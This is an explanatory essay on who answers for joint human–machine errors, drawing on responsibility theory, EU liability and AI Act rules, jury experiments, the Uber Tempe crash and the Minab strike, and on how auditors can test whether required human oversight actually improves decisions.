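A rule requiring equal error rates would reject even the machine in the first cancer example, where the miss rate fell from 12% to 4% in one group and to 7% in the other. Rejecting it would mean more missed cancers in both groups. The best argument for the rule is that the same people may face higher error rates from hospitals, lenders and courts, and that a society can reasonably refuse to let those disadvantages accumulate. But this seems a better reason to keep improving the system for group B than to withdraw it from everyone.

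Reducing total harm does not always require sacrificing fairness. *Man and machine* describes a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm's bail decisions could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while reducing racial disparities. In the example above, using the machine only for group A gives the fewest errors and leaves nobody worse off. Imposing 30 extra errors on group B is therefore hard to justify when the old process is still available.

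Choosing a process by race or sex may be unlawful, however, and many people would object to it even where it's legal. A clinic could instead choose based on the cause of the errors. If the software makes more errors on a type of scan that is more common in group B, the clinic can send every scan of that type to a second radiologist.

Often the evaluator won't know whether the machine has reduced errors for group A while increasing them for group B. In a trial with 500 members of group B in each arm, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 13% would have a 95% confidence interval from one point lower to seven points higher. An organisation that waited for a significant result would keep using the machine while group B bore the risk. It could instead require evidence that the error rate in each group rises by no more than a set amount, called a non-inferiority margin, before using the machine.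 But a small group might take years to supply enough cases, and members of group A would suffer avoidable errors in the meantime. Using the machine first for the kinds of case where the evidence is good, while collecting more evidence on the rest, reduces both the risk to group B and the avoidable errors in group A.

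## Deciding who answers for a joint error

When a radiologist and a machine both miss a woman's cancer, asking who was responsible can mean at least four things:

| Question | Test | Possible answers here |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the miss? | The outcome depended on what they did | The radiologist, the machine, whoever set its threshold |
| Who is to blame? | They caused it through a faulty act | The radiologist, if careless; a manager who skipped testing |
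| Who is liable? | The law makes them pay or punishes them | The hospital or the manufacturer, sometimes without fault |
| Who has to account for it? | They owe an explanation to someone who can judge it and impose consequences | The hospital, to the patient and the regulator |

Blame and accountability are related but distinct. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, FAccT 2022) uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of blame as causing harm through a faulty act. It takes its definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which requires an actor to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or regulator, that can question the actor and possibly impose a sanction.

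If the tumour was faint and the radiologist read the scan with proper care, the radiologist and the machine both caused the miss, but perhaps nobody is to blame. The hospital may still owe the woman an explanation. The machine can't be to blame, even when it is a cause. Cooper and colleagues repeat a comparison with a bullet, which plays a part in a shooting without intending anything.

### How accountability gets lost

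In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues apply them to machine learning.

One obstacle to assigning responsibility is the problem of many hands. A hospital's software may rest on a general-purpose model that one company built, a second trained on scans from several clinics, and a third installed. If the software misses cancers in women with implants, the cause could lie with any of those involved. Another obstacle is the habit of treating errors as "bugs" that nobody can prevent. People can also use the computer as a scapegoat, and software companies can write contracts that let them own a product without being liable for it.

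Machine learning makes the excuse about bugs more plausible, because even a good model makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94%, whose developers can describe any mistake as one of the expected 6%. Testing that explanation requires a record of many cases, since any single mistake is consistent with it. In 1,000 independent cases, a detector with 94% accuracy would make about 60 errors, with a standard deviation of 7.5. If it made 80, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the developers would need to account for the extra errors.

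It can also be unclear who deserves the explanation. If a machine misses more cancers in one group of women, its developer might have to answer to the whole group, whose risk went up, or only to the women whose cancers the machine missed. Cooper and colleagues leave this open. It seems reasonable that the developer owes the group an account of the error rate and each injured woman an account of her own case.

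### Too little blame, or too much for one person

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that learns may act on rules that neither its maker nor its operator chose or could foresee. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, an option he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible for what the machines do.

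Critics deny that unpredictable technology must create a responsibility gap. Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a gap would result from human choices about how to develop the technology and assign duties, so people can avoid one. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that there are several ways to hold someone responsible, and that unpredictable technology leaves some of them available.

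Part of the disagreement is about what someone must be able to foresee to be responsible for an error. The developer of software that reads mammograms can't predict which cancers it will miss, but can predict that it will miss about 30% of them. A hospital that knows this figure can fairly be held responsible for choosing the software and for the safeguards around it. The argument for a responsibility gap is stronger when nobody had seen that kind of failure before and competent testing would not have found it. Then there may be no one to blame, as sometimes happens with a new drug, but someone can still pay compensation and explain what happened.

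*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for avoiding responsibility gaps. The system must track human reasons, meaning that its behaviour changes when the morally relevant facts change. Its behaviour must also be traceable to at least one designer or operator who understood what the system could do and that others could hold them responsible for what it did.

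A system that reads mammograms fails the first condition if it reacts to the make of the scanner instead of signs of disease. It may fail the second if it misreads implants and nobody at the developer or the hospital knew enough about its abilities to foresee this. An advantage of the proposal is that a person can have meaningful control without approving every decision. But it doesn't settle whose reasons the system should track when patients, hospitals and developers want different things. Both conditions are also matters of degree.

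The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone gives way in a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they barely controlled and so protecting the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, stalled the plane. Accounts that cover only the pilots' mistakes omit the role of automation in leaving them unprepared.

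A gap and a crumple zone can occur together, because blaming the operator makes it easier for everyone else to avoid answering for the error. Identifying a crumple zone requires comparing the blame a person receives with the control they had. Two research groups have proposed ways to measure something close to control.

### How many changes would make an act decisive

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

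1/(1 + k)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what this party did. A party that was not a cause at all scores 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each supporter scores 1/6.

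Suppose again that the radiologist and the machine both miss a cancer. If a flag from either would have triggered a referral, each could have prevented the miss alone, so each scores 1. If a referral required both flags, each could have prevented the miss only if the other had also flagged the scan, so each scores 1/2. The scores add up to 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so they aren't shares of a total.

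If a rule required flags from five reviewers and all five missed the cancer, each would have a degree of responsibility of only 1/5. This is a numerical version of the problem of many hands. A hospital could lower everyone's degree of responsibility by requiring flags from more reviewers, without making anyone more careful.

In the more common arrangement, where the machine advises and the radiologist decides, the machine's score for a miss depends on how the radiologist would have responded to a correct flag. The machine scores 1 if the radiologist would have followed the flag, because its miss was then decisive, and 0 if the radiologist would have ignored it. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who were wrong adopted correct advice 34% of the time, so a rough guess at the machine's average score is 0.34. The average could be lower for shared misses, which tend to be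 harder cases.

Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected, given what they knew before acting. Suppose one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. After they fire, the one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A court may care more about what someone should have known. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effect has no blame relative to their actual beliefs, but may have a lot relative to what they should have known if the effect is in every textbook.

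Changing the referral rule can raise the radiologist's degree of blame while lowering their responsibility for a shared miss. Suppose the radiologist and the machine read scans at the same time and make independent errors, and the machine misses 30% of cancers. The radiologist clears a scan that has a 2% chance of showing cancer. If either can refer the patient, a cancer goes unreferred only if the machine misses it too, so the degree of blame is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. If both must flag the scan, clearing it always stops the referral, and the degree of blame is 0.02 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.017. This is almost three times as high, even though the radiologist's responsibility for a shared miss is half as great.

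### How much the human's information determined

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that the first measure only looks back at a known outcome, whereas a designer needs to know how much a person will contribute on average. Their measure is

human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here *Z* is the final action, *Y* is the machine's output and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An action that happens half the time has an entropy of one bit, and one that always happens has an entropy of zero. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains when we know the machine's output. If the person always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and the human share is 0. If the action has no statistical connection with the machine's output, the share is 1.

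Douer and Meyer apply this to a simulated weapon system that classifies objects as targets and lets a human make the final decision. They assume that the human has separate evidence and uses the machine's output perfectly. When the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, the human share falls below 20%, despite the human's formal authority. When the two are equally good, the human share is roughly 40–60% if both are very good and 60–80% if both are poor. The result is the same whether the human has to approve each attack or can only veto it, because the model ignores time pressure.

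The human's share of responsibility also increases when the human and the machine's designers disagree about the costs of errors. With a machine three times as sensitive as the human, the share can rise from under 10% to 40–50%, because the human has reason to distrust recommendations that reflect someone else's priorities. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop doesn't ensure that the human has much influence.

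In the Dane County bail trial, described earlier, the measure puts the judge's share at 83% in cases where the judge saw the risk score. In cases where the judge didn't see it, the share is 91%, calculated from what the score would have recommended. The measure therefore attributes 9% to a score that can't have influenced the judge. The judge and the score agreed partly because both responded to the same facts about defendants. So about half of the 17% attributed to the score in the first group would have appeared even if the judge hadn't seen it.

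The result also depends heavily on how one describes the action. For example, a user might approve 97% of an AI coding agent's commands. If the outcome is whether a command runs, the user's share is 100%, because the agent always proposes to run something and only the user's decision varies. If the outcome is which of 1,000 equally common commands runs, the user's share is about 2%. The second description seems to better reflect who controls what happens, but the formula provides no basis for choosing between them.

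Neither measure captures fault. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, and Douer and Meyer count influence over good and bad decisions alike. Both measures also attribute part of the outcome to the machine without identifying the people behind it, such as whoever trained it, set its threshold or bought it without testing it. The measures are most useful for showing that an operator had too little influence to deserve most of the blame.

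### What negligence and product liability require

Under negligence law, a patient must show that someone owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby injured them. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that American and German courts both ask roughly what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances. In the United States, lay juries usually decide this after hearing experts from both sides, while German judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts.

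Several parties may have to answer for a joint error. A radiologist may be negligent for reading a scan carelessly, a hospital for installing software it hadn't tested, and a developer for hiding a known weakness. In practice, the clinician is the easiest to sue. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review covering the UK and Ireland, found that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. Suing a developer is even harder when the model is opaque, because the patient has to show what went wrong inside it.

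Whether each party counts as a cause of a joint error also depends on the combining rule. Courts usually first ask whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's act. If a referral required both the radiologist and the machine to flag the scan, and both missed the cancer, each side can argue that the other's miss would have stopped the referral anyway, so on this test neither caused the injury. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the definition of cause behind the degree of responsibility with another legal test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. On that test both misses are causes, since either was enough to stop the referral.

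Under EU product liability rules, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU has had such rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, which settles a long dispute about the old rules.

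The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that they are likely. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise from its later updates.

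For joint errors, the most important provision is that a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. Suppose a patient loses €100,000 because defective software missed a tumour and a careless radiologist missed it too. The patient can claim the whole amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. If the hospital can't pay, the manufacturer bears the loss instead of the patient. (Compensation may fall if the patient was also at fault.)

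As of 5 December 2026, the new rules don't yet apply. Member states have until 9 December to put them into national law, and the rules will cover products that reach the market after that date. Software that a hospital already uses generally stays under the 1985 rules. The Commission proposed a separate directive on negligence claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims still depend on national law.

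The directive leaves two large gaps. First, a harmful error doesn't always make the manufacturer liable. A missed tumour doesn't prove that software is defective, because nobody is entitled to expect a detector to find every tumour. Claimants will probably need error rates, ideally for cases like theirs. A manufacturer may also escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, and this defence might cover some strange errors. Second, the directive covers only death, injury, and damage to property or data. Someone whom a judge wrongly detained because of a faulty risk score would usually have to find another legal route.

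### Whom jurors and operators blame

Experiments with hypothetical lawsuits suggest how juries might apply the negligence standard. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. That share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and almost 75% when the AI had found it.

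The rise to 75% may be reasonable. If the AI could find the bleed, it was probably visible, and the radiologist had received a warning. But the warning's value depends on how often the AI's flags are wrong. If 1% of scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 90% of those and 10% of the others, only one flag in 12 is right. Jurors who don't know this may think the radiologist ignored something close to proof. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced support for the patient from a half to a third.

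The radiologist's routine also affects blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up with 282 participants, again about a missed brain bleed that the AI had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, and 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points. A second look may therefore protect the radiologist even if it doesn't help patients. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, answering before seeing the AI's answer didn't improve accuracy.

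Tacconelli and colleagues tested treatment advice. Participants in their experiment read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a physician accepted or rejected an AI's recommended dose of chemotherapy, then rated the physician's decision from 1 to 7 for reasonableness:

| AI's advice | Physician's decision | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 |
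| Standard dose | Rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 |

Physicians who accepted standard advice were rated better than those who rejected it. For non-standard advice, accepting and rejecting were rated about the same, which Tacconelli and colleagues take as evidence that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. The evidence is fairly convincing for the US adults. For the German physicians, the 90% confidence interval for the difference reaches 0.67 points in favour of accepting, nearly as large as the 0.72-point gap for standard advice. The German sample was too small to show that accepting and rejecting non-standard advice were equally safe.

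The machine was not a defendant in these lawsuits. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people to divide blame between a human and a machine sharing control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one driver had made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, and about the same amount whether it was the human or the machine.

When both had failed to act, people blamed the machine less than the human. The machine's average rating, which combined the car and its manufacturer, was 57 when it was the main driver and a human was the backup. It was 68 when the backup was another machine, although the main driver behaved identically. In a second experiment, a fully autonomous car was rated 76 and a car with a human backup was rated 60. The effect disappeared in a third experiment, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one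 pedestrian and hitting five.

Chockler and Halpern's measure gives both drivers a score of 1 whenever either could have avoided the crash, whether the other driver is a human or a machine. The human's presence therefore reduced the machine's blame without reducing its causal role, which is close to what Elish feared. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers of such cars and suggest that national regulation may work better than lawsuits. Hidalgo's experiments found people harsher on machines after accidents, but they compared a human acting alone with a machine acting alone, so they don't contradict the reduced blame found here.

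How responsible operators feel depends on how much choice they have. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI ruled out unsafe actions and left each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from. Those with one option made better decisions than the others but felt less responsible for crashes. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference to decision quality or to how responsible participants felt.

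Faas and colleagues infer that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. The experiment gives designers little reason to do so, since accuracy improved only when no real choice was left. Feeling responsible is also different from being responsible. In the last emergency, all six actions led to a crash, so anyone who felt responsible for choosing the wrong one was mistaken. (The questionnaire came after all ten emergencies, so the ratings may partly reflect earlier crashes.)

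### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and it wasn't designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. When it detected the danger, a built-in delay meant to prevent false alarms held back emergency braking for one second. Vasquez had been looking down at a phone until about a second before the impact. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

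The National Transportation Safety Board named the distraction of the car's operator, Vasquez, as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for assessing risk inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and failing to address the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Other contributing factors were that the pedestrian, Herzberg, crossed outside a crosswalk and that Arizona's oversight of testing was weak.

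Uber reached a confidential settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

If braking by either Vasquez or the software would have prevented the death, both score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, like the radiologist and machine that could each have referred a patient. Vasquez was at fault, and so wasn't simply a scapegoat. But prosecutors charged only Vasquez, and the managers who had left one person to watch a mostly uneventful road never had to answer for it in court. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes that imbalance well, even though Vasquez had more control than some of the operators Elish had in mind.

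The software also failed the tracking condition, because a pedestrian has the same claim to safety outside a crossing as on one. Accountability, in Bovens's sense, was split between institutions. The Board obtained a detailed explanation from Uber but can't punish anyone, and the court, which could, heard only the case against Vasquez.

### The Minab school strike

The facts about Minab are much less certain. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck an elementary school in the southern Iranian town. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the US strike was a war crime. Other death counts differ.

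Most of what is publicly known about the cause of the strike comes from Bloomberg, which cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan's (2026) summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The title goes too far, since AI was only one of several reported causes. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven, a targeting system that uses AI, had recommended the site.

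The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the Iran school strike by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Erfan notes that President Trump had publicly blamed Iran. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

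Nobody has published who approved the strike, what that person saw or how long they had to check it. The retired general David Petraeus told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. An investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but the Pentagon had not released the results by late November.

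Even if Petraeus is right that a human made the final decision, that would establish only that person's role. If the person had only Maven's recommendation and the outdated records behind it, their share of responsibility on Douer and Meyer's measure could be close to zero. If they had a recent image of a school and ignored it, they would be far more to blame. If correcting any one of the reported failures would have stopped the strike, whoever failed to update the records and the person who approved the strike each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

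According to The Yeshiva World, US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The extra check will help only if it doesn't rely on the same outdated records. If it does, the software would approve the school as a target again.

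## Checking that required human oversight works

Some laws require a person to oversee a machine, in the hope that the person will catch its errors. An organisation can appear to comply by naming a reviewer and giving them an override button. An evaluator still has to find out whether the reviewer improves the decisions.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as tools for hiring or credit assessment. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to:

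- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The requirement on automation bias is weak, because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. The physicians in the Pakistani trial were trained to judge AI output, and faulty advice still lowered their scores.

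Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 4% of them, but if one copies the other, both will still confirm 20%.

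Organisations that use high-risk systems have duties too. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. The privacy association IAPP warns that companies tend to treat an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Neither source specifies what share of errors overseers must catch.

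These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private bank could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without meeting Article 14.

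### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if a contract makes the decision necessary, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

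The word "solely" might let a company avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the machine recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency gave her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, wouldn't disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It argued that its clients made the decisions.

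The Court held that SCHUFA's score is itself a decision when it plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't have the information. The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so it protects people even if they don't object.

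The Court didn't say how often a bank has to follow a score before the score's role is "determining", and the rate alone doesn't show how much staff rely on the score. If a bank refuses 95% of low scorers, its staff may be copying the score, or they may be checking each application and finding that the score is usually right. An evaluator could test this by hiding the score from staff for a random sample of applications. If staff still refuse about 95% of the low scorers, seeing the score makes little difference to their decisions, whereas a drop to 50% would mean it makes a large difference.

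The ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another. The same reasoning seems to cover a bank whose employees always follow its own model, but the Court didn't decide that case.

Article 22 may change. According to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), a European Commission proposal would stop treating it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member states left this proposal out. The member states agreed on their position on the wider package in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

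### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that the policies depend on people being able to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that research suggests people mostly can't. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and sometimes add their own biases.

If Green is right, these policies can do harm as well as fail to help, because they "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026, *Humanwashing*). Suppose a benefits agency buys a tool that wrongly flags 500 honest claimants for fraud, and its caseworkers clear 100 of them. The agency can truthfully report that a person approved each of the other 400 accusations. The caseworkers' presence makes a bad tool look acceptable, and when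 the errors come to light, they are in the moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a tool they didn't choose.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require the agency to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and to present evidence that people can oversee it as the agency proposes. The public would then have a chance to review the evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

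An agency could collect evidence from a trial like the one in Dane County. Such a test would be hard to pass, since the Dane County trial found no significant benefit from the score.

The evidence that the proposal requires before adoption can go out of date, so the agency would have to keep testing after approval. The radiologists who used software to look for blood clots, for example, rejected far fewer of its flags in the second year than at first. Green's test could also protect a bad existing process, because caseworkers who wrongly accuse 600 people a year without any tool wouldn't have to justify themselves. An agency should therefore have to report the error rates of both its current process and the proposed one.

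### Whether oversight sometimes works

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* is the best-known evidence that human oversight can work. A technical fault had caused a child welfare hotline's software to show staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In Dane County, the judge imposed unnecessary cash bail less often than if the decisions had followed the score alone. The child protection experiment in Colorado also had encouraging results.

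In all these cases, people had information that the machine lacked or had recorded wrongly. The hotline's staff, for example, had heard the caller's allegation. People can therefore oversee some machines in some settings, so Green's pessimism is too sweeping if meant as a general claim about human ability. But these successes also support the proposal, because an agency can't tell whether its own staff have this advantage without testing them.

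A different objection is that someone who may lose their liberty or their children is owed a decision by a person, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. A person can listen to them, recognise a reason nobody anticipated and take responsibility for the result.

This argument can't justify oversight by an official who spends twenty seconds on a file and always agrees with the score, because that official hasn't given anyone a human decision. Someone who holds this view should also want an audit, but one that checks whether officials consider each case, could decide otherwise and can give their own reasons.

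Providing human decisions may also lead to more errors. Suppose a machine alone would make 300 errors in 10,000 cases, and officials who use it would make 350. Requiring a human decision for everyone would then cause 50 more errors, and some of the people affected would have preferred the machine. If the agency provided a human decision only to people who asked for one, and 10% did, there would be about five extra errors if their cases were typical. Article 22 is roughly similar, since it lets people demand human intervention.

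### Why an override rate proves nothing

An organisation might cite its override rate, which is the share of the machine's outputs that reviewers change, to show that they are paying attention. Suppose reviewers at three agencies each check 2,000 yes-or-no decisions and override 5% of them, or 100:

| | Machine's errors | Errors fixed | Correct outputs overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
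| Agency A: careful reviewers | 100 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Agency B: reviewers override at random | 100 | 5 | 95 | 190 |
| Agency C: worse machine, every override right | 400 | 100 | 0 | 300 |

The override rate is the same at every agency, but Agency A's reviewers remove four-fifths of the machine's errors, while Agency B's almost double them. Agency C's reviewers never override a correct output but miss three-quarters of the errors.

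If *q* is the share of overrides that are right, then for yes-or-no decisions

errors left = machine's errors − overrides × (2q − 1)

Overriding the machine reduces the number of errors only if people are right in more than half of the overrides, leaving aside cases where both they and the machine are wrong. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people were right in only about 42% of these overrides, so they did worse than the machine alone.

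The threshold changes if the two kinds of error aren't equally harmful. Suppose caseworkers override the machine only to grant benefits it would refuse. If a wrongful refusal does four times as much harm as a wrongful payment, overriding is worthwhile if more than one override in five is right.

An auditor can tell the three agencies apart by asking experts to re-decide a random sample of cases without knowing what the machine or the reviewer chose. The sample has to include outputs that reviewers accepted, because overrides alone don't include the errors that reviewers missed. Among 200 accepted outputs, the experts would find about one error at Agency A, ten at Agency B and 32 at Agency C. A sample of 50 overrides gives a rough estimate of *q*. If 35 of them were right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 81%, which is enough to show that more than half of overrides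 are right.

### What an auditor should check

Leiden University (2026) describes a chapter in which the legal scholar Melanie Fink organises the requirements of Article 14 around the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system and the environment they work in. An auditor can turn these into questions that records and observation can answer:

| Question | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
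| Does the reviewer have authority? | Permissions, past overrides | A manager must approve overrides but not acceptances |
| Does the reviewer have time? | Cases per day, minutes per case | A proper check takes longer than the time available |
| Does the reviewer have information? | What appears on the screen | The reviewer sees only the score and the data behind it |
| Does anyone learn from overrides? | Logged reasons, later outcomes | Nobody knows which overrides were right |
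| Does overriding carry a penalty? | Targets, appraisals, complaints | Reviewers answer for wrong overrides but not for wrong acceptances |
| Does anyone look for patterns? | Reports across reviewers | Each reviewer sees only their own cases |

The easiest thing to check is whether reviewers have enough time. Someone who reviews 140 files in a seven-hour day has three minutes for each. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, they can properly review at most a quarter of the files.

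Penalties for overriding the machine can discourage even a skilled reviewer from correcting its errors. Suppose wrong overrides and wrong acceptances do equal harm, so a reviewer should override whenever the machine is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override causes the reviewer four times as much trouble as a wrong acceptance, they have an incentive to override only when they are at least 80% sure the machine is wrong. They will then let through many errors they suspect. An informal penalty, such as a long form that appears only when someone clicks "override", has a similar effect.

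Scoring overrides against real outcomes takes longer, and selective labels sometimes make it impossible. If a loan officer refuses someone the machine would have approved, for example, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid. A borrower who gets a loan may take years to default, by which time an organisation that deletes its logs after the six-month minimum will have no record of the override. It should keep the logs longer where data protection law allows, along with the reviewer's reasons, which the system may not log automatically.

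Someone also has to look for patterns across cases. If a fault affects one case in 500, a reviewer who handles 500 cases a month sees it about once a month and may think nothing of it. Twenty such reviewers together see it about 20 times a month, but only a person who can view all their overrides will notice the pattern. That person needs the power to have the machine changed or withdrawn.

The auditor should also compare error rates between groups, which can require sensitive data such as ethnicity. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect bias, and only in exceptional cases. The 2026 amendments also allow organisations that use these systems to do so where strictly necessary.

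### Where the 2026 accounts disagree

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce risk. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a more demanding test than checking whether someone has an override button.

The framework has at least three layers of oversight. A radiologist who corrects a report provides real-time oversight, a developer who notices rising errors and retrains the model provides systemic oversight, and a compliance officer enforces rules and contracts. Monitoring works only if overseers can get the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention works only if they can act and a suitable action is available.

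Effective oversight can also mean several things, and an auditor should ask which one an organisation is claiming:

- Handover means that a person takes over when the machine fails. An auditor can simulate a failure.
- Error detection means that a person catches wrong outputs. An auditor can use planted errors.
- Synergy means complementarity. Showing this takes a study that measures all three arrangements.

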